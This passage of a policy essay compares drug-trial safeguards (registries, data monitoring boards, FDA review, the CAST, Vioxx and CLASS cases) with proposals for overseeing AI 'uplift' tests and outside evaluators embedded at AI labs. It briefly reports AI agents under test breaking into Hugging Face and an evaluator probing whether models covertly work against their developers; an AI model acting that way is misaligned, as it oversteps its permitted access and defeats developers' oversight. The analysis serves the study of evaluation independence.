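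A developer might decline to hand over its plan. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) suggests a penalty for that. It proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, sort safety claims by how much outsiders can check. Public evidence could support a claim in full. Evidence that only a confidential panel had seen could support a strong but qualified claim. A developer that would not show its evidence even to such a panel could mention the result as background, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

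If this rule applied to uplift tests, developers would have a reason to use the sealed registry, because a developer that refused could no longer cite the test as proof that its model is safe. As proposed, though, the rule would bind only researchers who submit papers to one conference and would not affect safety reports on a company's own website.

### Tests that a developer runs before registering

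A registry, sealed or open, does not reveal tests that a developer ran before registering. This is a much bigger problem for AI than for drugs. A drug company cannot quietly run a late-stage trial several times and register the version that worked, because each attempt takes years, requires hundreds or thousands of patients, and cannot happen without the FDA knowing. An AI developer can run a set of test questions in an afternoon. It can try a dozen combinations of model version, prompts and tasks, register the one that gave the answer it wanted, and rerun that one exactly as registered.

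*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found developers doing something similar on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models. Visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. The paper found that the site let some companies test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The paper found no private tests from academic laboratories.

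Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is the model's true strength plus some chance error, and the highest score probably includes an error in the model's favor. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

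The scores had margins of error of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. If the errors follow a bell curve, the better of two identical copies will on average score 0.56 standard errors, or about 6 points, above the true value. The best of 27 will average about 2.0 standard errors, or 22 points, above it, even though the model hasn't improved.

A company's versions usually differ, so part of the gain from choosing among them is real. If a company releases the version that scored best, its customers may get a better model. But Singh and colleagues point out that the site did not guarantee that the public could use the version on the leaderboard.

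Most of the team worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had its own models on the site. The team disclosed this and said it began the study after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's models less often than those of larger rivals. The paper also gives two different figures for the simulated advantage, about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. The two identical copies are stronger evidence than the simulation because they went through the real voting system.

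A company wants a high score on a leaderboard but would choose its lowest for a safety report, and repeating a test can easily produce either. The planners' test would detect a real increase only about 37 percent of the time. A developer that ran three such tests would have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one null result for its safety report and a 75 percent chance of getting at least one significant benefit for its sales presentation.

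A developer could not easily hide three trials with 200 officers each, so repeating tests in private is mainly a problem with small pilots and tests without participants. These can still distort a large trial, because a developer could use them to find the planning exercises on which its model is weakest and then register a trial that uses only those exercises.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. The site's operators could enforce both rules because every test runs through their website. When a developer tests a model on its own computers, no outside organization has that control.

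Complete run logs could partly make up for this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, distinguishes a developer's report from a log of each run, which records the prompts, the model's answers, the scores and the settings. Testing software can write such a log automatically, and it could add to each entry a hash of the one before. The developer could then deposit the latest hash with the registry every week. If someone later removed a run, the remaining entries would no longer match the deposited hash.

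Developers should still be able to test early, because engineers need to test a model repeatedly while they build it and a ban would make the model less safe. The log would let the custodian count these earlier tests. A registered null result that followed 40 private runs on the same exercises would deserve much less weight than one with no earlier runs.

An employee could still run a test outside the logging software, and a few hundred questions take so little computing power that nobody would notice. Governments would face a similar problem on a larger scale if they had to tell whether companies were obeying an international agreement to restrict AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods for doing this, including registering research plans in advance and keeping records for inspectors to request.

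Two of Scher's other methods would suit uplift tests. One is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. A developer's staff could sign a similar statement about unlogged tests. The other is to pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. These methods would not catch every hidden test, but they would make it riskier to ask a team to run one.

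### What the STREAM standard supplies

AI developers already have a checklist that covers some of the same points. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, charities and AI companies, then set out 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for how a developer should describe its tests in a model report, the document it publishes when it releases a model. A reader can score each criterion as met, partly met or not met.

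Several criteria match the entries in a registration. The report must identify the model versions tested and the safety filters in place, and describe how the developer elicited the model's abilities, including limits on time and computing. It must also state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the developer set those levels before or after the test. The developer can show secret details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's confirmation. In one of the standard's sample texts, an imaginary developer sends its criteria for a higher risk rating to the British and American institutes before it starts testing, which is close to the sealed registration described above.

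In other ways, STREAM goes further than a drug registry. The report must state who graded the answers, how often the graders agreed and how human experts did on the same test. It must also include how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether staff disagreed about them.

McCaslin and colleagues' standard cannot replace registration, because it applies to a report that the developer writes after the test. A developer that runs ten tests and reports one can meet every criterion for that test. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of runs behind each published figure, but not for a list of every test the developer ran. They also ask developers to say whether they registered in advance how they would interpret the results, but as the criterion is worded, a developer that admits it did not can still receive full credit.

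McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a model report can meet it even if the tests are badly flawed. They also note that the first version applies only to benchmarks in chemistry and biology. Uplift studies with human participants and tests of military tasks would need further criteria.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard, which came out after all three. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. None met the other seven, which included a full account of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. All three researchers had helped to write the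 standard, but they let the companies' safety teams comment on the scores before publication.

A reasonable choice of test can hide a model's improvement. OpenAI tested o3 on questions about problems in virology laboratories, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and the older model o1 scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent.

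OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out. A registration would have shown that OpenAI chose the format before it saw the scores, if it did. Readers still would not have learned from it that the easier questions might be unable to separate the two models. STREAM addresses that by requiring a developer that departs from the recommended version of a test to say so and explain why.

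## What do data monitoring boards do, and could one watch uplift tests?

Registration records a trial's plan before it starts and its results after it ends. Someone also has to monitor the results while the trial runs, often for several years, in case the drug is harming patients. A sponsor that did this itself could stop the trial when the results looked favorable or change the plan to suit the trend. Sponsors of most large trials therefore give the job to a data monitoring board, a small group of outside experts who see the results as they accumulate and advise whether to continue.

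### How a board works

The sponsor usually picks and pays the board's members, who take no part in running the trial. They typically include specialists in the disease and at least one statistician, and sometimes an ethicist. Before the members see any results, they and the sponsor agree on a charter that sets how often the board will meet, who may attend, what the members will see and how strong the evidence must be before they recommend stopping the trial.

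In a double-blind trial, even the sponsor's staff should not know who is taking the drug. An independent statistician, usually at a university or a contract research firm, holds the list that links each patient to a treatment. Before each board meeting, the statistician combines that list with the latest results and writes a report comparing the groups, which only the board receives.

Most meetings begin with an open session, in which the sponsor's staff report on recruitment, missing data and other matters that do not reveal which group is doing better. The staff then leave, and the board and the statistician discuss how the groups compare in a closed session. Afterwards the board sends the sponsor a short recommendation to continue the trial, change it or stop it. The board normally gives no reasons for a recommendation to continue, because even saying that the trend is encouraging would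 reveal something about the results.

A firewall separates the people who have seen the comparison from the people who run the trial. Without it, a company could change its primary endpoint to whichever outcome was going well, or tell investors how the trial was going. The sponsor may refuse the board's recommendation, but few do, since a company that overruled its board and turned out to be wrong would have to explain itself to the FDA and probably to a court.

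### Why a board needs a stopping rule

If a drug does nothing, a single test at the customary 5 percent level has a one in 20 chance of a false positive. If the board tests the data five times, at equal intervals, and stops the trial the first time the difference is significant, the chance rises to about 14 percent. That is lower than the chance of at least one false positive in five separate trials, about 23 percent, because each look includes all the patients from the earlier ones.

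In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a stopping boundary that is very strict at first and relaxes as data come in. With five looks at the data, the difference between the groups at look k must be at least 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors, which is 4.56 at the first look and 2.04 at the last. The table shows how unlikely a result must be, if the drug does nothing, before the board may stop the trial.

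| Look | False-positive chance so far, using 5 percent every time | O'Brien-Fleming requirement at this look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 4.1% |

With these requirements, the chance of a false positive over all five looks is 5 percent, but the board can stop the test early only if the results are extreme. In the hypothetical test with planners, the first look would come after 20 planners in each group. If four of the 20 without the model succeeded, at least 19 of the 20 with it would have to succeed for the board to stop.

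Charters often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Doctors need firm proof before they adopt a new treatment, but a board can ask a company to stop giving people a drug without first proving that it kills them. Members also use their judgement and treat the stopping boundary as a guide.

A developer that checked its own uplift test after every session could stop at the first significant gain and give the result to its sales staff, or stop while the groups were still small if it wanted a null result. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary prevents the first but not the second, so the charter would also have to require the developer to finish the test unless the board advised otherwise.

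### When US rules require one

FDA regulations require a board only for emergency research on patients who cannot consent, such as people in cardiac arrest. Since 1998 the National Institutes of Health, the main American public funder of medical research, has also required one for the multi-site trials it funds if the treatment could harm participants. In other trials, the sponsor decides whether to have one.

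The FDA's March 2006 guidance recommends a data monitoring board for large trials that measure deaths or serious illness, and describes how to keep the board independent. In February 2024 the agency published a draft replacement. Neither document binds sponsors, but a company that ignores the guidance may have to explain why when it applies to sell the drug.

### Three boards

People who have survived a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), funded by the US government's heart institute, tested whether the drugs did so. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and included in the main comparison only those whose extra beats were suppressed, so the treatment appeared to doctors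 to be working.

In April 1989 the board recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, according to a report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that August. The risk ratio was 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5). A doctor with 65 patients on the drugs would have seen about five die, instead of the two expected on placebo, and could easily have attributed the difference to bad luck. Only someone who saw the combined data by group could have noticed the pattern.

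Merck's VIGOR trial of Vioxx (rofecoxib) went differently. It compared Vioxx with the older painkiller naproxen in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, to show that Vioxx caused fewer stomach bleeds and ulcers. According to NPR's *Conflicted Safety Panel Let Vioxx Study Continue* (2006), the board learned in November 1999 that 79 patients on Vioxx had had serious heart problems or died, compared with 41 on naproxen. The groups were about equal in size, so if the drugs were equally safe, chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 2,000 trials. That is stronger evidence than the O'Brien-Fleming rule requires at the second of five looks.

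The board let the trial continue and asked Merck to plan a separate analysis of heart events, for which it had set no boundary. There was a case for that decision, since Vioxx was clearly protecting patients' stomachs and, without a placebo group, nobody could tell whether Vioxx was harming hearts or naproxen was protecting them. But NPR reported that the board's chair and his wife owned more than $70,000 of Merck stock, and that he agreed to consult for the company for 12 days at $5,000 a day. Nobody has shown that this changed his advice, but boards exist partly to prevent such doubts.

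The article, published in November 2000, reported heart attacks in 0.4 percent of patients on Vioxx and 0.1 percent on naproxen. Five years later the *New England Journal of Medicine* published an expression of concern because the article had left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. Including them raised the Vioxx count from 17 to 20, against four on naproxen. Merck's side answered that the three heart attacks came after the planned cut-off date. That date was a month earlier for heart events than for stomach events.

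Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after the outside board of a later trial recommended stopping that trial. In the trial, 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other clots. A sponsor-paid board can therefore give a company very bad news, at least when the comparison is clear.

On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79 percent effective against symptomatic illness in a trial of more than 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. The figure counted cases up to 17 February. The trial's data monitoring board had seen later cases, and wrote to the company and to government officials that the efficacy was more likely between 69 and 74 percent. Early the next morning the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had convened the board, announced that the board was concerned that the company might have used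 outdated information. Within three days AstraZeneca published a figure of 76 percent, and the final article reported 74 percent.

The difference mattered little for the vaccine, but the case shows how a board can check a company's public statements. The board had newer data than the press release and could complain to a government institute. The boards of CAST and the vaccine trial answered to public bodies, whereas Merck had assembled VIGOR's. Three cases can't establish that this affected the outcomes, but they suggest asking who besides the company receives a board's warning.

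### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised something that resembles a monitoring board. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and on 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do so too and to give them employee-level access. OpenAI was under particular pressure because in July AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

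A monitoring board sees the comparison between treatment groups, which the independent statistician keeps from the sponsor. An evaluator embedded at an AI company learns only what the company already knows or could find out, and only if the company agrees to show it. The evaluator therefore depends on the company both for evidence and for permission to return.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack. Two of its staff and a contractor from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment from OpenAI, and says this is its standard policy.

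METR refuses money from the companies it evaluates and from their employees, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*, an Argentine profile. This is stricter than medicine, where a company normally pays the members of its monitoring board. METR can afford the policy because donors support it. Its *Updates* page reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. According to the profile, some METR staff used to work for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

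METR still depends on the companies for access to their models and the computing credits to run them, as its *Featured Research* page discloses. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose its access, much as the VIGOR chair could have lost Merck's consulting fee.

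Other evaluators do have contracts with the companies they assess. According to a second-hand summary of OpenAI's policy by Stan Ventures, the company pays assessors in money or subsidised computing, and the amount never depends on what they find. OpenAI has chosen Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as one of its evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi remarks that Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. The post also repeats a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A drug company that had tried to buy a statistician's firm would normally choose a different statistician for its trial.

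Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares evaluators with the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund to pay evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A common fund would remove the pressure that comes from being paid by the company under evaluation, but that company would still control access to its models.

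### What they see and what they may publish

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stay off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what was removed.

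Anthropic is creating three levels of evaluator, and METR is the only one at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level get more information than those at the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redaction. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit whose virology test separated o3 from o1, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Of the reviews announced so far, this is the closest to military uplift, but SecureBio has the weakest right to publish. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

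OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table sets them beside Anthropic's, using the terms that Reuters and thezvi describe.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto, but narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Risk report chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval |
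| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Terms not in either account |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of the company's own alignment tests | Nothing on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Problems that appear during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

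Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but may not do so solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

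This rule would be reasonable for trade secrets but is harder to defend for safety problems, because an employee's account may be the first evidence of a problem and the company decides whether to confirm it.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the evaluators' teams and picks which of its staff they may speak to, and that it sets different terms for each group. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that the four evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages and will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The agreements also fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI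 calls them a first phase and links them to its commitments under the White House AI accord it signed in September.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of permanently stationing inspectors in the largest banks. But bank inspectors work for a government agency and a bank cannot ask them to leave, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

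Outside reviewers can also receive more material than they can analyze themselves. In the July investigation, METR's team had so much that it had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which the team said had much worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones. The review did not cover how OpenAI had investigated the attack or how it planned to prevent another. A monitoring board gets a few dozen pages from a statistician who knows what the members need. Reviewing a military uplift test with fixed endpoints would be much more like that than like an open-ended search through agents' messages.

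### Whether they see results before sales staff do

The terms Reuters describes govern what METR can see and publish. They do not stop anyone at Anthropic from seeing the results first, and the comparison with Anthropic's own risk teams suggests that METR and those teams will see them at about the same time. Transluce will examine tests that OpenAI has already run.

Letting developers see interim results hardly matters in most safety research, where engineers have to see a fault to fix it, but it matters more in a test of military uplift. A sales team that knew after two sessions that the model was helping planners could put the interim result in a bid to a defence ministry. A manager worried about a capability threshold could end the exercise while the result was still uncertain. The contracts that The Intercept obtained require developers to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform,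 so the Pentagon might also learn the interim result before any evaluator did.

Keeping the scores away from the company would prevent this, but giving an evaluator full access to the company's systems would not. An AI developer could arrange that separation more easily than a drug maker can. A contractor would assign the planners, collect their work, send it to the graders, and give the developer nothing until the test was over.

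### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and that it seemed to imply he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes or reports both accounts.

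In an open letter of 8 October, the three said they had followed the working norms of the time and coordinated with board members and senior executives when communicating with outsiders. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they denied leaking to the press and said Wang had told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email. They asked OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a pretext for withdrawing from its partnerships with outside evaluators.

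OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Its 9 October statement, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and says the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. In the statement, OpenAI also promised to announce contracts with outside assessors within weeks, and it did so in November. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* notes that OpenAI did not say what the further breach was, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

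Either way, the effect on the remaining staff could be the same. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to third parties, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Evaluators who rely on employees to tell them where to look will learn less if those employees are afraid.

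A monitoring board's charter deals with this by naming who may contact the board, about what, and through which channel. Employees who follow the charter can cite it in their defence, and the company can cite it when it finds an employee going around it. If OpenAI and METR had such a document in the summer, neither has cited it. METR made a related proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

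### What California's experts recommended

In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked a panel of four experts how California should strengthen its AI safety laws. One idea in his order was to make frontier developers host a designated outside auditor in their laboratories, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The panel's report, published on 18 November, recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

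Several of the recommendations address weaknesses that the evaluators' agreements don't fix. CalMatters reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that was not independent or competent enough. Under the recommendations, the state would also consider assigning auditors to companies, so that companies no longer choose their own. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

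Having the state assign auditors would do the most for their independence, because an auditor that upset one company would still get the next assignment. The panel also wants a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, but the money would go to a public computing service, not the auditors. Companies would apparently still pay for their own audits, as drug sponsors pay their monitoring boards. The legislature would have to pass a law to put any of this into effect, and a state panel has no authority over the classified work that developers do for the Pentagon.

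### A board for military uplift

A board for a military uplift test would need perhaps five members with security clearances. Four would be a statistician, a former operational planner, a weapons engineer and an elicitation specialist who could tell whether the developer had tried to get the best out of its model. The fifth could be a lawyer or ethicist. None should own shares in the developer or its competitors, or accept work from them until a couple of years after the test. A pooled fund of the kind Siegel-Singh suggests would pay for the board. The board would send its warnings to the developer's safety committee and the custodian of the sealed registry on the same day.

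The capability threshold would serve as the stopping boundary. In the registered version of the planners' test, each group has 220 planners and the threshold is a doubling of the success rate. After every 88 planners, an outside statistician would calculate the confidence interval for the uplift ratio, using the O'Brien-Fleming figures (4.56 standard errors at the first look, 2.04 at the last) instead of the usual 1.96. If the whole interval were above 2, the board would raise the alarm.

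Suppose 20 percent of planners succeed unaided and 60 percent succeed with the model, a ratio of 3, and the results follow these rates closely. At the third look, after 264 planners, the interval runs from 1.83 to 4.92, so the board waits. At the fourth, after 352 planners, it runs from 2.07 to 4.35, so the board acts.

A model that raises the rate from 20 to 45 percent, a ratio of 2.25, has also crossed the threshold, but it would probably never trigger the alarm. The final interval would run from about 1.64 to 3.08. Under the registered plan, a model passes only if the whole interval is below 2, so the board would report that the test had not cleared the model.

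A model with no effect would produce an interval below 2 by the third look, if the results matched the true rates. The board should still finish the test, because a few more planning exercises endanger nobody and give the planners more time to learn to use the model.

The CAST board protected patients by stopping their treatment with a deadly drug. In a planning exercise, the danger lies in who gets the model next, so stopping the exercise protects nobody. A board watching an uplift test would therefore advise the developer to hold or restrict the public release until it had added the safeguards that its framework requires at the threshold. A defence ministry may still want the model because the uplift is large, so the board would need to give separate advice on public release, on delivery to the military customer and on protecting the model from theft.

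Security clearances create a conflict of interest that drug boards do not have. The government decides who gets a clearance, and many people with the right experience work for the armed forces or their contractors. A board could therefore be independent of the developer but still depend on the military customer, who wants the model to be good. It would help to appoint some members through a body outside the defence ministry, and to publish members' past employers even if the test stayed secret.

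A data monitoring board could watch only the uplift trials that a developer brought to it. It would have little to do in a test without human participants, which can finish before any interim review. It also could not monitor the model after the test, when users find new uses for it or the developer removes a safety filter for one customer.

The developer could refuse the board's advice, just as a drug company can. AstraZeneca corrected its figure within days because its disagreement with its board was public. Members of a cleared board could go to prison for giving the press a classified result, so their advice would matter only if the custodian, or some other official outside the company, had the power to act on it.

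## What does FDA review add to a company's own evidence?

A data monitoring board can only advise a company, but the FDA can keep the company's drug off the market. The U.S. Code section *New drugs* bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The company has to submit its full trial results, which FDA staff reanalyse. The FDA does not normally run trials itself, so the company still chooses the clinics and collects the data. Review is therefore much better at catching a flattering account of a trial than at catching data that were wrong from the start.

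### One application, from first dose to decision

Suppose a company wants to test a promising blood pressure drug in people. It first sends the FDA its animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first trial. The trial may begin if the agency does not object within 30 days, but the company will later need the agency's explicit approval to sell the drug.

Before the large late-stage trials, the company usually meets FDA staff to discuss the control group, the primary endpoint and the number of patients. The U.S. Code (2020) requires the FDA to put any agreement on a trial's design and size in writing. After testing begins, the agreement can change only if the company consents in writing or the head of the reviewing division decides that a substantial scientific issue has come up. The written agreement mostly protects the company from a reviewer who has second thoughts,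 but it also records what the company agreed to test.

After the trials, the company files an application that must include full reports of the studies that investigated whether the drug is safe and effective, including the unsuccessful ones. It also sends the data on each patient. The FDA's statisticians repeat the company's calculations and then run their own, for example by changing how they account for patients who dropped out, whereas European regulators have mostly relied on the companies' analyses. FDA inspectors also visit some of the clinics and compare the data with patients' medical records.

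In a difficult case, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts, who question the company and the agency's reviewers, usually in public, and then take a nonbinding vote. The FDA either approves the drug or sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems that prevent approval. After it approves a new drug, it publishes its reviewers' reports. Turner's team used such reports to find the antidepressant trials that had never appeared in journals.

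### The company has to prove its case

Since 1938 companies have had to show the FDA that a new drug is safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required them to show that the drug works. The law requires "substantial evidence", defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims (quoted in *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson*, a 1972 opinion of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit).

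Under the FDA's rules on applications, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), an adequate and well-controlled trial needs a valid comparison, steps to limit bias and a reliable way to measure the result. If a disease runs a predictable course, the company may sometimes compare its patients with earlier, untreated patients.

The burden of proof is on the company. In a case the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1973, the maker of drugs containing citrus bioflavonoid had submitted no adequate and well-controlled studies, and the FDA withdrew its approvals without having to show that the drugs failed. Under the act that Congress first passed as *P.L. 75–717* (1938), the agency can also withdraw an approval years later if new information leaves a drug without substantial evidence that it works.

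A drug maker must show that a drug works before selling it, so a null result on benefit keeps the drug off the market. An AI developer, by contrast, can cite a null result on uplift as a reason not to add safeguards.

The FDA long interpreted the plural "investigations" as requiring at least two successful trials. If a drug does nothing, a single trial has about a one in 40 chance of showing a significant benefit. If the company runs only two trials, the chance that both do is one in 1,600. A company that ran five trials of a useless drug would have about a one in 170 chance of at least two successes, so the rule protects patients best when the agency knows about every trial.

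### The later months of the CLASS trial

Arthritis patients who take older painkillers such as ibuprofen for months sometimes develop bleeding ulcers. G.D. Searle hoped that its painkiller Celebrex (celecoxib) would be safer for the stomach, but the FDA approved it with much the same ulcer warning as the older drugs because there was too little evidence to change it. Searle ran the CLASS trial to get the warning changed. The company was in effect trying to prove that its product did less harm, which makes the case unusually similar to an AI developer's safety test.

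CLASS enrolled 8,059 patients at 386 sites in the United States and Canada. About half took celecoxib, at two to four times the usual dose for arthritis. A quarter took ibuprofen and a quarter took diclofenac, both at common doses. The primary endpoint was serious ulcer complications, meaning bleeding, perforation or blockage.

*Gastrointestinal toxicity with celecoxib vs nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (*JAMA*, September 2000) reported only the first six months of results. Celecoxib's advantage on the primary endpoint was not statistically significant. When the researchers added less serious ulcers that caused symptoms, patients on celecoxib had significantly fewer cases, about 2.1 per 100 patients a year versus 3.5 on the other drugs, and the article's conclusion rested on that combined figure.

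The FDA had the rest of the data. In the same month, its medical officer James Witter finished his review, which counted the complications for the whole trial (Witter 2000, *Medical Officer Review*). These are his totals, leaving out six events whose timing made the drug an unlikely cause.

| Period | Celecoxib (3,987 patients) | Ibuprofen or diclofenac (3,981 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| First six months | 11 | 20 |
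| After six months | 6 | 1 |
| Whole trial | 17 | 21 |

Chance alone would have produced a difference as large as the one observed about 9 percent of the time at six months and 45 percent of the time over the whole trial. Under a stricter definition of bleeding, patients on celecoxib had 17 complications and those on the older drugs had 14.

The reversal after six months is based on only seven events. If the drugs were equally risky, a split at least as uneven as six to one would happen about one time in eight. The later data take away most of the evidence that celecoxib was better than the older drugs, but they are too few to show that it was worse.

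Searle argued that patients with delicate stomachs had dropped out early from the older drugs, leaving tougher patients who rarely bled. Witter tested this with the company's own data. Moderate or severe stomach symptoms led 9.6 percent of diclofenac patients to leave the trial, compared with 7.5 percent of celecoxib patients, which fits Searle's argument. But the figure for ibuprofen was also 7.5 percent, and complications had stopped in that group too. More ibuprofen patients left for other reasons, so the company's explanation remains possible. Witter found it inadequate and wrote that a trial designed for the purpose could test it.

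Witter also checked individual case forms. The trial did not count complications that began within the first two days of treatment, and it excluded the case of a 72-year-old woman on celecoxib under this rule. Her form recorded that she first noticed black stools, a sign of bleeding, on the ninth day, but someone had typed in an addition dating them to the second day. He commented that one could argue the case did not fit the spirit of the rules. Counting it would barely have changed the totals, but readers of the journal article could not have known about the decision to exclude it.

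Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe (2002), in *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?*, compared the published article on celecoxib with the original trial plans. Searle had planned two trials, lasting up to 15 and 12 months. The company was to claim an advantage only if celecoxib led to fewer ulcer complications than the older drugs, both when they were pooled and when each was compared separately. Celecoxib met neither condition.

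In *Pharmacia's response to editorial*, Geis (2002) wrote for the company that then owned Celebrex that the design, analyses and outcome definitions had been set in advance, and that the authors had reviewed all the data before settling on the six-month analyses. But Witter's review describes the separate six-month analysis as a modification and gives the sponsor's reasons for making it.
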